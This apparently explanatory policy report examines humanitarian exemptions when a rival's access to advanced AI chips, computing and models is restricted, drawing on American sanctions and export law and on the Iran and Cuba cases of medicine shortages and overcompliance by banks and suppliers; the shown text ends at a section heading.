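# Humanitarian exemptions when a rival's access to advanced AI is restricted

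## Humanitarian exemptions and the ways access to AI is restricted

A humanitarian exemption, which lawyers also call a carve-out, is a rule that leaves food, medicine, health care or relief outside a restriction on trade or finance. Governments have written such rules into embargoes for decades. Restrictions on artificial intelligence are much newer. The United States began limiting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and since then governments and companies have also begun to withhold rented computing power and AI models. An exemption designed for grain and antibiotics may not work for chips, computing power and models.

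Suppose pathologists at a cancer hospital in Shanghai want to send biopsy images to an American AI model that China cannot lawfully get, and ask which tumours are likely to spread. If they are refused access, some patients will get a later or worse diagnosis, and the refusal may bring no security benefit, since a few thousand questions about tumours are of little military use. If they are allowed access, someone at the hospital may lend the account to a weapons laboratory, or a Chinese AI company may use it to collect millions of answers and train its own model on them. Even if the hospital does exactly what it promised, the health ministry, which no longer has to pay for computing in the cancer ward, may give its chips to the army. It is also possible that Washington grants permission but the hospital still can't use the model because no bank will handle its payment.

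An exemption can fail because permitted help never arrives or because the rival gains something strategic from it. A common cause of missing help is overcompliance, where a bank, shipper or software company refuses lawful business because of the cost, uncertainty or risk of penalties. Leakage is any strategic benefit the rival gains through an exemption.

Leakage takes several forms, which call for different remedies. Diversion is moving the exempted item to a forbidden user or use, as when a server bought for a hospital turns up in a missile institute. Substitution occurs when the recipient uses the item as promised, but this frees the rival's own resources for other purposes. An end-use check (a visit or other verification after delivery that an item is where it should be and is used as the buyer promised) can catch diversion but not substitution, because in substitution the recipient has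 kept its promise. Substitution frees resources only to the extent that the rival would have paid for the service itself. If the hospital would otherwise have gone without, the exemption frees no resources, and this is also the case in which it does the most good.

Collecting a model's answers to train another model is called distillation. It is also a form of leakage, even though the original model never leaves its owner's computers and the hospital may have received all the diagnoses it asked for. These problems arise because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same chips and models have both civilian and military uses, so nobody can tell a harmless shipment from a harmful one by looking at the goods.

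### Sanctions, export controls and company bans

Economic sanctions and export controls are the two main legal tools a government can use to withhold AI. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares the American versions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and focuses on the parties to a transaction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and focuses mainly on items on the Commerce Control List. An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence if the buyer or intended use is forbidden.

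A sale under a full embargo is unlawful unless a permission covers it, but BIS's *General Prohibitions* allow an exporter to sell without a licence unless the regulations require one.

Permissions come in two basic kinds. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying. A specific licence goes to one applicant for one transaction or project, and the applicant has to wait for it. EU law calls the power to grant a specific licence a derogation. Export controllers call a standing permission a "license exception", which, according to BIS's *License Exceptions*, allows, under stated conditions, exports that would otherwise need a licence. A standing permission is easy to use, but a hospital's supplier must judge whether it applies, and a cautious supplier may decide that it does not. A specific licence removes that doubt but adds months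 of paperwork.

The Commerce Department has wide discretion over licensing. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, it may create licensing exceptions that further the statute's aims and may impose a new licence requirement by writing to a single company. It would not need a new act of Congress to create a medical exemption for AI chips.

Apart from sanctions and export controls, developers of hosted models choose which countries they serve, and they enforce that choice through their terms of service and by blocking accounts. They may exclude a country to avoid any risk of breaking the law, to prevent distillation, or because they regard its government as dangerous. A humanitarian exemption does not override this decision, because it permits a supplier to act but does not compel it to. The Shanghai hospital might therefore need a sanctions permission, an export permission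 and a willing company, and an official who grants one of the permissions may not have secured it access.

### The five things a government or company can withhold

"Access to AI" covers five different things, and an exemption may be sensible for one but reckless for another. They differ mostly in who remains in control after a hospital receives what it asked for.

| What the hospital receives | Who can control its use after delivery | What the hospital keeps if the supplier cuts it off |
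|---|---|---|
| Chips, and servers built around them | The owner; the seller can only refuse repairs and updates, and governments can ask for end-use checks | A working machine |
| Remote computing: use of chips in a data centre elsewhere, rented over a network | The data-centre operator, who can close the account | Whatever it has already computed, including any model it has trained |
| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up an AI model | Anyone with a copy | The whole model, with the ability to run and alter it |
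| A hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers and answers requests over a network | The provider, who can monitor, limit or stop its use | The answers it has already received |
| Finished products and results: a scanner, a single-purpose diagnostic program, a drug, a laboratory report | The hospital | The product or result, which does one job |

The gap between legal and practical control is widest for chips. American regulators claim authority over a controlled chip long after its sale, and a second buyer in the same country may need a licence just as the first did. But the chip works even if nobody applies for one, so regulators can enforce the rule only if they learn of the violation and have some leverage over whoever committed it.

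Weights are even harder for regulators to control than chips, because a file of weights can be copied and kept in many places at once. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes weights combined with the model's architecture as the entire functioning model, so handing them over probably counts as releasing the technology itself. A hospital that receives the weights can remove any safeguards, and so can anyone it gives a copy to.

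Suppliers of remote computing and hosted models can cut off a customer's access at any time, but they may not detect misuse. A data-centre operator knows how much computing a customer uses but may know very little about what the customer is computing. The provider of a hosted model sees each question but has to work out who is really asking it, and someone patiently collecting the model's answers to train another model can make their questions look like a clinic's.

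The switch that limits leakage also makes the help unreliable for the people the exemption is meant to serve. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the most capable models is now a privilege granted by the state that produces them, which can withdraw it in days and without notice. They are writing about the cyber defence of friendly countries, and a hospital in a rival country is in a weaker position. Its doctors would be unwise to build a treatment pathway on a service that might be withdrawn in the next diplomatic dispute.

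This tension is much weaker for finished products and results. Nobody can train a frontier model with a pathology report or turn a tumour-marking program into one that designs weapons, so the supplier's loss of control matters much less. But finished products and results give the hospital less flexibility. It can use only what someone else has chosen to make, and there may be no product for a patient with an unusual cancer.

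### What American law already exempts

Congress has written medical and humanitarian limits into several statutes, all of them before AI was a concern. They overlap untidily.

The oldest of these exemptions is in IEEPA, the 1977 act under which presidents impose most American sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section gives the President broad power over transactions with foreign countries in an emergency, but he may not regulate or prohibit donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine "intended to be used to relieve human suffering". He can override this limit by determining that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that they respond to coercion of the donor or recipient, or that they would endanger American forces in actual or imminent hostilities. The first ground is very flexible because the President himself judges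 whether his ability would be impaired, and sanctions orders often make this determination in advance.

Even without an override, the donations limit is narrow. It protects only gifts, so it does not cover a hospital's purchases. It also protects only "articles", a word that fits a box of syringes much better than an account with an AI provider. Under the U.S. Code, a donor who misjudges the limit risks a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before any adjustment for inflation. A company asked to donate a few thousand dollars' worth of service might therefore decline.

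IEEPA also denies the President power over "information or informational materials", whether traded commercially or given away. Congress added this limit, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover every format and medium of transmission. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. The limit does not protect some information, including material that falls under the espionage laws and exports controlled for nonproliferation or antiterrorism reasons under two sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed those two sections in 2018 but did not update IEEPA's reference to them.

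The Harvard Law Review essay calls it arguable that an AI model or its answer is informational material, and notes that a company has already made this argument in federal court. If judges accept it, the result could be perverse, because the Treasury reads the exception as covering material that already exists at the time of the deal. A file of model weights already exists by then, but an opinion on one patient's biopsy does not exist until the doctor asks for it. The exception would therefore protect the weights, which a government has the most reason to withhold, more readily than the medical opinion, which it could most safely share. The exception applies only under IEEPA. The export-control regulations leave out some published software and information but have no equally broad equivalent.

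The strongest protection is the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 (TSRA). The U.S. Code's *Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement* chapter defines a "unilateral medical sanction" as any prohibition, restriction or condition on exports of medicine or medical devices that the United States imposes for foreign policy or national security reasons. The President may not impose one unless he reports to Congress 60 days ahead and Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. An approved sanction lapses after two years unless Congress votes to renew it. TSRA covers sales as well as gifts, and it binds the President whichever statute he acts under, so it limits export controls as well as sanctions.

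TSRA has large exceptions. It covers only unilateral measures, which excludes those that the UN Security Council orders and those that the United States imposes under a multilateral regime whose other members have agreed to do substantially the same. If Washington persuaded its allies to adopt a common AI control that covered medical software, TSRA would not apply. War and imminent hostilities also suspend the protection. Sellers need one-year licences for Cuba, Taliban-held territory and governments that Washington classes as sponsors of terrorism, except North Korea and Syria. TSRA also does not protect anyone who unlawfully ships medicine to designated terrorist groups, according to the text reproduced in CounselStack's *Application of the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act*.

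The TSRA exception that matters most for AI covers goods on export control lists. According to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, TSRA does not affect sanctions on any medicine or medical device that is "controlled on any control list established under" the Export Administration Act of 1979 "or any successor statute". ECRA replaced that act in 2018, and the relevant list is the Commerce Control List. TSRA therefore does not protect medicine or medical devices on that list. It also does not protect those on the separate munitions list, or anything used to help make missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

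This gives the executive branch more discretion than the joint-resolution procedure suggests. Congress barred the President from restricting medical exports without its consent, but the President's own Commerce Department can end that protection for a type of device by adding it to a list the department writes.

The export regulations have their own humanitarian exemption, *Gift parcels and humanitarian donations (GFT)*, which is published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It lets individuals send parcels worth up to $800, normally one a month to the same person. American charities may send larger donations for health, food, clothing, shelter and education, free of charge to the beneficiary, if they have experience in verifying that goods reach the intended recipients. To monitor donations, a charity can keep permanent staff in the country, send its own people on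 spot checks, or use another charity's monitoring. This is a sensible way to address diversion, and it makes the donor responsible for checking.

The eCFR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 740* lists everything a charity may send under the exception for humanitarian donations, including medicines, vitamins, hospital and laboratory equipment, medical devices, seeds, bedding, hand tools, books and soap-making equipment. It has no entry for computing or AI services. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in the text of July 2026, allows exporters to send controlled AI chips or servers to China without a licence only under a short list of exceptions, which does not include the one for humanitarian donations.

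### Three products for one hospital

Suppose the Shanghai hospital asks American suppliers for three things. The first is a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared as a medical device. The second is an account with a general-purpose AI model, to which its doctors would describe difficult cases. The third is a server with eight controlled AI chips, on which the hospital would run its own models.

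The mammogram program has the best claim. TSRA uses the food and drug statute's definition of "medical device", which depends on the maker's intended use and includes products intended to diagnose disease. Software can qualify. In 2016 Congress removed some kinds from the definition, such as programs for hospital administration, but kept software that analyses medical images. FDA clearance is good evidence that a program is a device, but the statutory definition is what counts. If the program is not on the Commerce Control List, TSRA protects it, and an American charity could also donate it. China is under no general American embargo, so the exporter would ordinarily need no licence, and TSRA makes it hard for the President to impose a licence requirement. But TSRA may not protect the program if the maker keeps it on its own computers and the hospital uploads its scans, because TSRA's wording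 is about exports of devices and the maker then looks more like a service provider than a device exporter.

The general-purpose model might help the doctors more than the mammogram program does, but none of the medical exemptions clearly covers it. Its maker sells it for writing, programming and many other uses, so it is not a medical device, even when a doctor uses it for diagnosis. It is also not on the list of permitted donations. But the export rules may not apply to it at all. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. In practice, the obstacle is likely to be the company's own ban.

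A developer could try to change this by packaging the same model as a diagnostic product and seeking clearance for it. That might well bring it within TSRA, but the underlying model would be just as capable, and just as useful to a distiller who got hold of an account. A test of intended use works for a scalpel, which has few other uses. For a general model, the result depends on how the developer markets it, even though leakage depends on what the model can do.

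None of the medical exemptions described so far covers the server. Its chips are on the control list, so neither TSRA's protection nor the donations exception applies. Commerce's special exception for medical devices going to Russia and Belarus has the same limit. According to the eCFR, it covers only unlisted devices and their parts. The hospital's supplier would have to apply for a specific licence.

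The same kind of chip might reach the hospital inside a scanner. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 774*, equipment specially designed for medical use counts as unlisted even if it contains listed components, unless those components are listed for nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons reasons. Commerce lists AI chips for a different reason, regional stability, so on the wording alone a scanner built around one would be an unlisted medical device, and TSRA would protect it. The rule covers treatment and the practice of medicine. An archived copy of the *Statements of Understanding* from 2008–09 expressly excludes medical research, so a cancer institute that wanted chips to develop new diagnostic models could not rely on the rule.

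### The restrictions in force in December 2026

By December 2026, American export controls covered AI chips, as well as large-scale remote computing for companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The remote computing rule, which took effect on 19 November, also deleted the control-list entry for model weights. Hosted models had no list entry, but an order to the AI company Anthropic in June had shown that Commerce was willing to restrict them by letter. The European Union banned certain AI services to Russia, and companies' own bans covered much of what government rules did not.

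## Iran: medicine that was legal to sell and hard to pay for

The United States banned trade with Iran in 1995, but its rules exempt food and medicine, and TSRA makes it hard for a president to end the exemption. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and by November he had restored all the sanctions lifted under it. They included secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran even when no American takes part.

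Iran bought most of its imported medicine outside the United States. Between April 2018 and April 2019 its central bank allotted $3.2 billion in foreign currency to medical importers, more than half of it in euros. The American exemption could therefore work only if banks and manufacturers in places like Frankfurt and Seoul were willing to rely on it.

### One sale of a cancer drug

Human Rights Watch reported in *Maximum Pressure* (2019) that MAHAK, an Iranian charity that treats children with cancer, had no pegaspargase in May 2019. The World Health Organization lists this leukaemia drug as an essential medicine. A European manufacturer could lawfully have sold MAHAK some, but it would first have had to classify the drug and make sure that a licence covered it. It would then have needed a bank, an insurer, a shipper and an Iranian importer who could pay.

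Classification was the easiest step, though not trivial. OFAC's general licences covered most medicines and basic medical supplies, but excluded certain vaccines, biological and chemical products, and devices that might also be used to make weapons. Pegaspargase is a biological product made from a bacterial enzyme, so a careful manufacturer would have checked whether it was covered. Ingredients caused more trouble than finished drugs. In spring 2019, a bank in a country that still had American permission to buy Iranian oil told clients that raw materials for medicine "are not a medicine", and that it would handle only raw materials from its own country. According to Human Rights Watch, OFAC's guidance contained no such limit.

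Products not covered by the general licences needed a specific licence. Between October 2014 and September 2016, American companies and organisations filed 1,595 applications for humanitarian trade with Iran, and OFAC issued 556 licences. It granted 28 of the 108 applications for medicine and 499 of the 1,246 for medical equipment. Some applicants may have withdrawn or may not have needed a licence, so these figures are not refusal rates. But most applicants did not receive a licence, even though relations were unusually good in those two years.

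Payment was the step most likely to fail. The importer's bank in Tehran had to send money to the manufacturer's bank in Europe, usually through a third bank where one of them held an account, and every bank involved had to agree. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which works with Afghan refugees in Iran, spent a year looking for a bank that would transfer aid money from governments. It also spent hundreds of thousands of euros on legal advice to show banks that the transfers were lawful. In September 2019 its head, Jan Egeland, said that no bank was yet willing to take the risk.

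Insurers and shippers faced a similar choice for a smaller fee. An insurer might have to pay a claim to an Iranian company, and a carrier would have to pay for services at an Iranian port or airport. Either could decide that a few boxes of medicine were not worth a legal review. In ABC News' *Iranians face soaring prices for medicine* (2026), Reza Majdzadeh, a health researcher at the University of Essex, made the point about drug and shipping companies that a sale can be "legal on paper" and still never take place.

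The importer needed a permit from Iran's drug regulator and had to use it to buy foreign currency at a subsidised rate from an Iranian bank. This made it hard to pay by *hawala*, an informal network of brokers who settle payments on trust, which was slower and more expensive anyway. The manufacturer also had to know who really owned the importer. In April 2019 the United States designated the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with many affiliated organisations, as a terrorist organisation, and medicine bound for a designated organisation loses the exemption.

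These obstacles compound. If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of lawful sales would be completed.

### Why banks refused

A bank that charges half a per cent on a €500,000 medicine shipment would earn €2,500, which a day or two of a sanctions lawyer's time could use up. If a mistake might cost the bank €50 million, a one-in-20,000 chance of making it would also cancel the fee. These numbers are illustrative, but real penalties have been much larger. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. BNP's offence was systematic concealment over many years and had nothing to do with honest medicine sales. But other banks learned how much a sanctions case could cost, while refusing a medicine payment cost them almost nothing.

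Washington's choice of legal authority increased the risk. In November 2018 the Treasury put at least 37 Iranian banks on its list of blocked parties. OFAC held that even a humanitarian transaction could bring sanctions if it involved someone it had designated for supporting terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. So a European bank's risk in handling a payment for pegaspargase depended on which Iranian bank sent the money and on what legal ground that bank had been designated.

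On 20 September 2019, after an attack on Saudi oil installations that the United States blamed on Iran, the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's central bank under its counter-terrorism authority. Human Rights Watch described the central bank as the last Iranian institution able to handle foreign exchange for humanitarian imports. Within a month, the deputy head of Iran's drug importers' association said South Korean banks had stopped dealing with Iranians and Korean companies were cancelling medicine sales one by one. An official at Iran's drug regulator confirmed that the sales had stopped. Both men had an interest in blaming sanctions, but the timing supports them. With the exemption for medicine unchanged, the only difference was the legal status of the bank behind the payments.

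Some manufacturers also refused to sell to Iran. More than 800 people in Iran have epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that makes the skin blister, and a charity gave them special foam dressings for free. After the sanctions returned, the European company that made the dressings stopped selling them to Iran. In March 2019 it told the charity that it would do no business relating to Iran for the time being, including business "under any form of exemptions to the US economic sanctions". The charity's lawyer said Iranian-made dressings often stuck to the blisters and caused excruciating pain.

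This is a particularly clear case of overcompliance because the company put its reason in writing. It knew about the exemption and chose not to use it, so clearer guidance on what the exemption covered would probably not have changed its decision.

Legal pressure sometimes worked better. A British sanctions lawyer told Human Rights Watch that she had to get involved in litigation for any client trading with Iran, even in exempt goods. Banks often processed the payment once she threatened to sue, but this took so long that some clients gave up trading with Iran. A large drug company might accept the litigation and delay for a big order, but would be unlikely to do so for a few hundred dressings.

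### How bad the shortages were

Human Rights Watch interviewed 27 people between November 2018 and October 2019, among them doctors, importers, drug-company employees, aid workers and lawyers. It also corresponded with several Iranians who had complained on social media that they could not find medicine. Iran did not answer the group's request to visit, so the group could not inspect hospitals or sample pharmacies. It wrote to 27 drug and equipment companies that had sold to Iran, and none supplied any information. These accounts are good evidence of how sales failed, but they only weakly support any estimate of how often that happened.

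The doctors and experts interviewed reported no acute nationwide lack of medicine, but they described growing difficulty for patients with rare diseases who depended on imports. MAHAK also lacked mercaptopurine and vinblastine, two other essential cancer drugs.

The best data come from a survey of 242 Iranian epilepsy patients by Ali Asadi-Pooya and colleagues, covering August 2018 to February 2019. Of those taking imported drugs, 72% reported significant difficulty getting them, compared with 30% of those taking Iranian-made drugs. A problem with foreign payments could explain this large gap, but so could a collapse in the currency, which makes all imports more expensive. Without a similar survey from before the sanctions, nobody can say how much of the difficulty was new.

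European trade figures show a smaller effect. In 2018 the EU exported about $807 million of medicine and $150 million of medical supplies to Iran. Each figure was about $40 million lower than in the two previous years, a fall of roughly 5% for medicine and 21% for supplies. But the full sanctions returned only in November 2018, and importers had six to nine months to bring in a drug after receiving the currency for it, so most of any effect would have come later. National totals can also hide the losses that matter most here, because dressings for 800 people are too small a part of an $800 million trade to visibly change the total.

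Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, founder of the media company Bourse & Bazaar, found that Iran paid significantly more per kilogram than Pakistan for European medical exports. The difference could reflect the cost of finding a willing bank and shipper. It could also be that Iran imports a more specialised and expensive mix because it makes most of its ordinary drugs at home.

### Sanctions or Iranian mismanagement?

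Washington replied that it had never sanctioned medicine. In 2013, OFAC issued guidance telling foreign banks that they could finance medical sales to Iran as long as no designated bank or other prohibited party was involved. On this view, the Iranian government was to blame if Iranians could not get medicine.

Iran's currency policy did damage. In April 2018 the government offered importers of essential goods dollars at 42,000 rials each. By August 2019 a dollar sold for about 116,000 rials on the open market, so anyone who obtained dollars for medicine and sold them could nearly triple their money. Iranian newspapers reported that well-connected businesses were misusing subsidised currency. Much medical equipment did not qualify for the subsidised rate, and the owner of a private hospital in Tehran said new models were out of reach.

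Iran needed foreign medicine, although the head of its drug regulator said that the country made 97% of the medicines it consumed. The remaining 3% made up roughly 30% of the market's value, and a third of the medicines made in Iran depended on imported materials. At least 240 of the 433 drugs on the import list for March to November 2018 were on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

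Mismanagement can explain high prices and missing subsidies, but not why a European company turned away a charity that wanted to buy dressings, or why Korean banks withdrew just after the central bank's designation. The two explanations are also linked, since Trump's threats to leave the nuclear agreement helped bring down the rial, which made the subsidised dollars so profitable to steal. The evidence shows that overcompliance kept some lawful medicine out of Iran, but not what share of the shortages it caused.

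Washington's reply is also hard to reconcile with what its officials said at the time. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told CBS News that things were much worse for the Iranian people under the sanctions and that this would lead them to rise up. A compliance officer at a European bank who heard this could reasonably doubt that Washington much wanted the exemption to work.

Little in this evidence suggests that medicine sales themselves strengthened Iran's military. Diversion was mostly commercial, with people stealing subsidised currency or smuggling drugs to neighbouring countries where they cost more. Substitution is also less of a worry with sales than with gifts, because a buyer who pays full price for pegaspargase has less foreign currency left for missiles.

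### Three repairs

On 27 February 2020 OFAC issued a general licence that allowed Iran's central bank to take part in humanitarian sales that were otherwise lawful. This removed the legal obstacle that the Treasury had created five months earlier by designating the bank. Nobody has to apply to use a general licence, so there is no count of the payments it made possible. Banks still earned small fees on these payments and risked large penalties, which had led them to refuse even before the designation.

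The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, which began on the same day, was meant to address the banks' fear directly. According to the Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect*, the US Treasury assured participating banks that their payments complied with American law. In return, exporters and banks gave the Swiss economics ministry detailed information about their business, their Iranian partners and each transaction. The assurance worked like a comfort letter, in which a regulator tells a particular company that it will not be punished for a transaction it has described. A bank with such an assurance does not have to judge for itself whether general guidance covers its case.

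The Swiss law firm MME (2020) wrote that banks had withdrawn completely from any business with Iran, although humanitarian goods remained exempt. In January 2020, a pilot payment through the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement (SHTA) covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. Swissinfo reported that the first regular transaction followed in July, for a drug that treats iron overload, but that the ministry gave neither the seller's name nor the value. In February 2021, a ministry spokeswoman said that the channel was still functioning, according to ISNA's *Corona vaccine transactions can be conducted through SHTA if needed* (2021). The ministry does not seem to have published a total for the channel.

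The Swiss channel's design limited its use. Companies had to be based in Switzerland, though foreigners could own them (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement*, 2020). A German drugmaker with no Swiss subsidiary could not use it. Both the exporter and the Iranian buyer had to go through vetting, which is tolerable for a €2 million order but not for a small one. The channel also supplied no money, so Iran still needed foreign currency that a Swiss bank would accept. Much of its oil revenue was in foreign accounts it could not freely use.

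France, Germany and Britain had tried another method in 2019, when they set up a company called INSTEX. It was meant to match trades so that no bank would have to send money between Europe and Iran. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that sold medicine to Iran, while inside Iran the medicine importer would pay the exporter of the goods.

INSTEX completed one transaction in four years. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* describes it as a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth around €500,000, completed in March 2020, while GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction* puts the value at around £500,000. In March 2023 the shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to liquidate the company.

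According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), European exporters, mainly of humanitarian goods, wanted to use the company, but Iran blocked it for political reasons and agreed to only one transaction. That may well be true, but INSTEX also had an economic problem. It had to match European exports to Iran with imports from Iran, and European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when Washington cancelled the waivers that had allowed them. That left much less Iranian trade to offset sales of medicine. Iran had hoped that INSTEX would rescue some of its ordinary trade, so a company that could deliver only medicine was disappointing.

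INSTEX's owners also could not promise its customers protection from US penalties, whereas the Swiss channel had that promise from the US government, the only one able to give it. This is the best argument for comfort letters, but their main weakness is that the government whose penalties banks fear also decides how many to write.

A later arrangement provided the money that the Swiss channel had lacked. In September 2023 the United States let about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, to be spent only on humanitarian goods. Critics objected that the money would free other Iranian funds for military use. This worry about substitution was more serious than with an ordinary sale, because Iran was gaining access to money it had been unable to spend. But the strength of the objection depended on how much medicine Iran would otherwise have bought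 with its other funds. The United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

### Renewed sanctions and war

The UN's earlier sanctions on Iran returned in late September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement. The EU then restored its own sanctions, including a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. The EU sanctions had exceptions for medical trade, but European banks that had feared only American penalties now had to check the EU's rules as well.

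War with the United States and Israel followed in early 2026, and the US Navy has blockaded Iran's ports since June. Most medicines and ingredients used to arrive by sea, so importers switched to more expensive air freight, but new American sanctions on Iranian airlines halted some international flights in September. Iranian officials say airstrikes damaged more than 40 pharmaceutical factories, including some that made cancer treatments.

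On 24 August 2026 the Treasury began a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast to cut Iran's remaining financial links. It suspended five general licences, covering academic exchanges, conferences, sport, some education and personal remittances. The licences for food, medicine and medical devices remained in place "for now", according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2026). But ending remittances still affects access to medicine, because Iranians pay more than 70% of health costs themselves, according to Euronews' *War, sanctions and inflation leave Iran short of hundreds of medicines* (2026). An American can no longer lawfully send money to help a sick parent in Tehran.

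Specific licences became harder to get on 10 September. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced that the office would presume against granting any licence for Iran, except where the law required it or in circumstances such as a risk to life. A hospital that needs an unlisted cancer drug should qualify under the risk-to-life exception, but the maker of a hearing aid or a dental machine might have to argue that TSRA requires OFAC to grant the licence.

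Banks have more reason to fear handling Iranian payments than they did in 2019. On 28 August the Treasury proposed to cut off the Egyptian bank Banque Misr's five branches in the United Arab Emirates from the American banking system. It alleged that more than 100 possible Iranian front companies had moved about $1.8 billion through them, according to Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). A week later it sanctioned a Turkish bank that it accused of handling tens of millions of dollars in transactions for the IRGC's foreign arm, according to VOA (2026). Neither case concerned medicine, and if the allegations are correct, both banks were helping Iran's government evade sanctions on a large scale. But a bank elsewhere in the Gulf deciding whether to process a payment for pegaspargase has now seen the penalties a bank can face for serving the wrong Iranian customers.

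*Irans Arzneimittelkrise* (Khalifa, 2026) reports that about 800 medicines were in short supply in September 2026. The price of paracetamol with codeine had risen almost fivefold in a year, and that of gabapentin, which treats epilepsy and nerve pain, had more than tripled. *Trump's sanctions, inflation and a collapsing economy leaves Iran's sick exposed* (Salem, Gharagozlou and Karimi, 2026) describes a 35-year-old woman in Tehran who tried seven pharmacies before she found the drug she needed to keep her kidneys from failing. ABC News reported little sign of major shortages in hospitals, however.

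It is even harder than in 2019 to say how much of this is due to overcompliance. The currency has lost half its value since the war began, and insurers owe pharmacies about $270 million. The blockade and the bombed factories would have caused shortages even if European banks had all been willing to help.

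## Cuba: food sales under simple rules, medicine sales under inspection

The United States has embargoed trade with Cuba since the early 1960s. Food and medicine are both exempt, but the procedures differ. An American company that sells frozen chicken to Havana has to notify the Commerce Department and wait about two weeks. One that sells an ultrasound scanner needs a specific licence, and the US government must be able to check how the hospital uses the scanner. Both companies deal with the same Cuban government and the same nervous banks, so comparing their sales gives some idea of how much inspection reduces sales.

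The medical exemption is older than the food exemption. The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 tightened the embargo after the Soviet Union collapsed, partly by barring foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba, but it allowed medical sales under inspection. In 2000, Congress made large commercial food sales possible with TSRA, but left medical sales to Cuba under the 1992 act.

### Selling chicken and selling a scanner

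The chicken exporter first checks that its product counts as an agricultural commodity and is not on the Commerce Control List. It then notifies BIS online, and one notice can cover a series of shipments. BIS has two business days to pass the notice to the State Department, the Defense Department and other agencies, which have nine more business days to object. If an agency objects, for example because the product isn't an agricultural commodity, BIS treats the notice as a licence application. If none objects, the exporter gets confirmation on the twelfth business day and can ship.

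According to BIS's *Cuba export controls*, the exporter then has 12 months to sign a contract and another 12 to deliver. The buyer has to pay cash or borrow from a bank outside the United States. Nobody checks who eats the chicken, although the buyer may be a state company and soldiers could eat some of it.

The scanner's maker uses the same online system to apply for a specific licence, which the 1992 act requires for every medical sale. Under eCFR's *§ 746.2 Cuba*, BIS will generally approve medicines and medical devices, but it can refuse if the buyer is reasonably likely to re-export the item, or if someone is reasonably likely to use it for torture or other human rights abuses. It can also refuse anything that "could be used in the production of any biotechnological product", or any item if American officials have no way to check, on site or otherwise, that it will serve its intended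 purpose and benefit only the Cuban people.

Under the act, as reproduced by Justia, the export is allowed only if this verification is possible. The manufacturer cannot meet that condition alone, because Cuba has to let someone into the hospital. A 2009 BIS guide requires monitoring of all medical sales and donated equipment, and exempts only medicines donated to non-governmental organisations for humanitarian purposes. In the guide, BIS offers to help exporters with the monitoring but does not say who will visit the hospital.

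The biotechnology exception is much broader than the re-export exception because it covers any item capable of the forbidden use. Cuba has a large state biotechnology industry, which earns foreign currency and uses some techniques that also have military applications. But the industry also supplies Cuban patients, and hospital laboratories use some of the same equipment as vaccine factories.

BIS lets exporters supply Cuba's private businesses with many goods without a licence, but TSRA and the 1992 act exclude medicines, medical devices and farm products from that exception. An exporter can therefore send fuel to a private restaurant in Havana without a licence, but needs one to send antibiotics. Individuals can send most medicines in gift parcels, but not to hospitals controlled by the Cuban government, which controls nearly all of them.

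### Almost 200 to one

The U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council's *Economic Eye on Cuba* (2025) gives yearly figures for both kinds of export. The Council is a business group in New York. Adding up its yearly figures gives these totals:

| Period | American food and farm exports to Cuba | American medical exports to Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | $2,487 million | $2.5 million |
| 2009–2014 | $2,351 million | $3.7 million |
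| 2015–2018 | $896 million | $20.3 million |
| 2019–2024 | $1,831 million | $12.9 million |
| January–May 2025 | $205 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $7,770 million | $39.9 million |

Food sales began in December 2001, reached $139 million in 2002 and peaked at $710 million in 2008. Medical sales had been legal since 1992 but totaled $9,416 in 2003. These figures exclude donations.

### How much of the gap is due to inspection?

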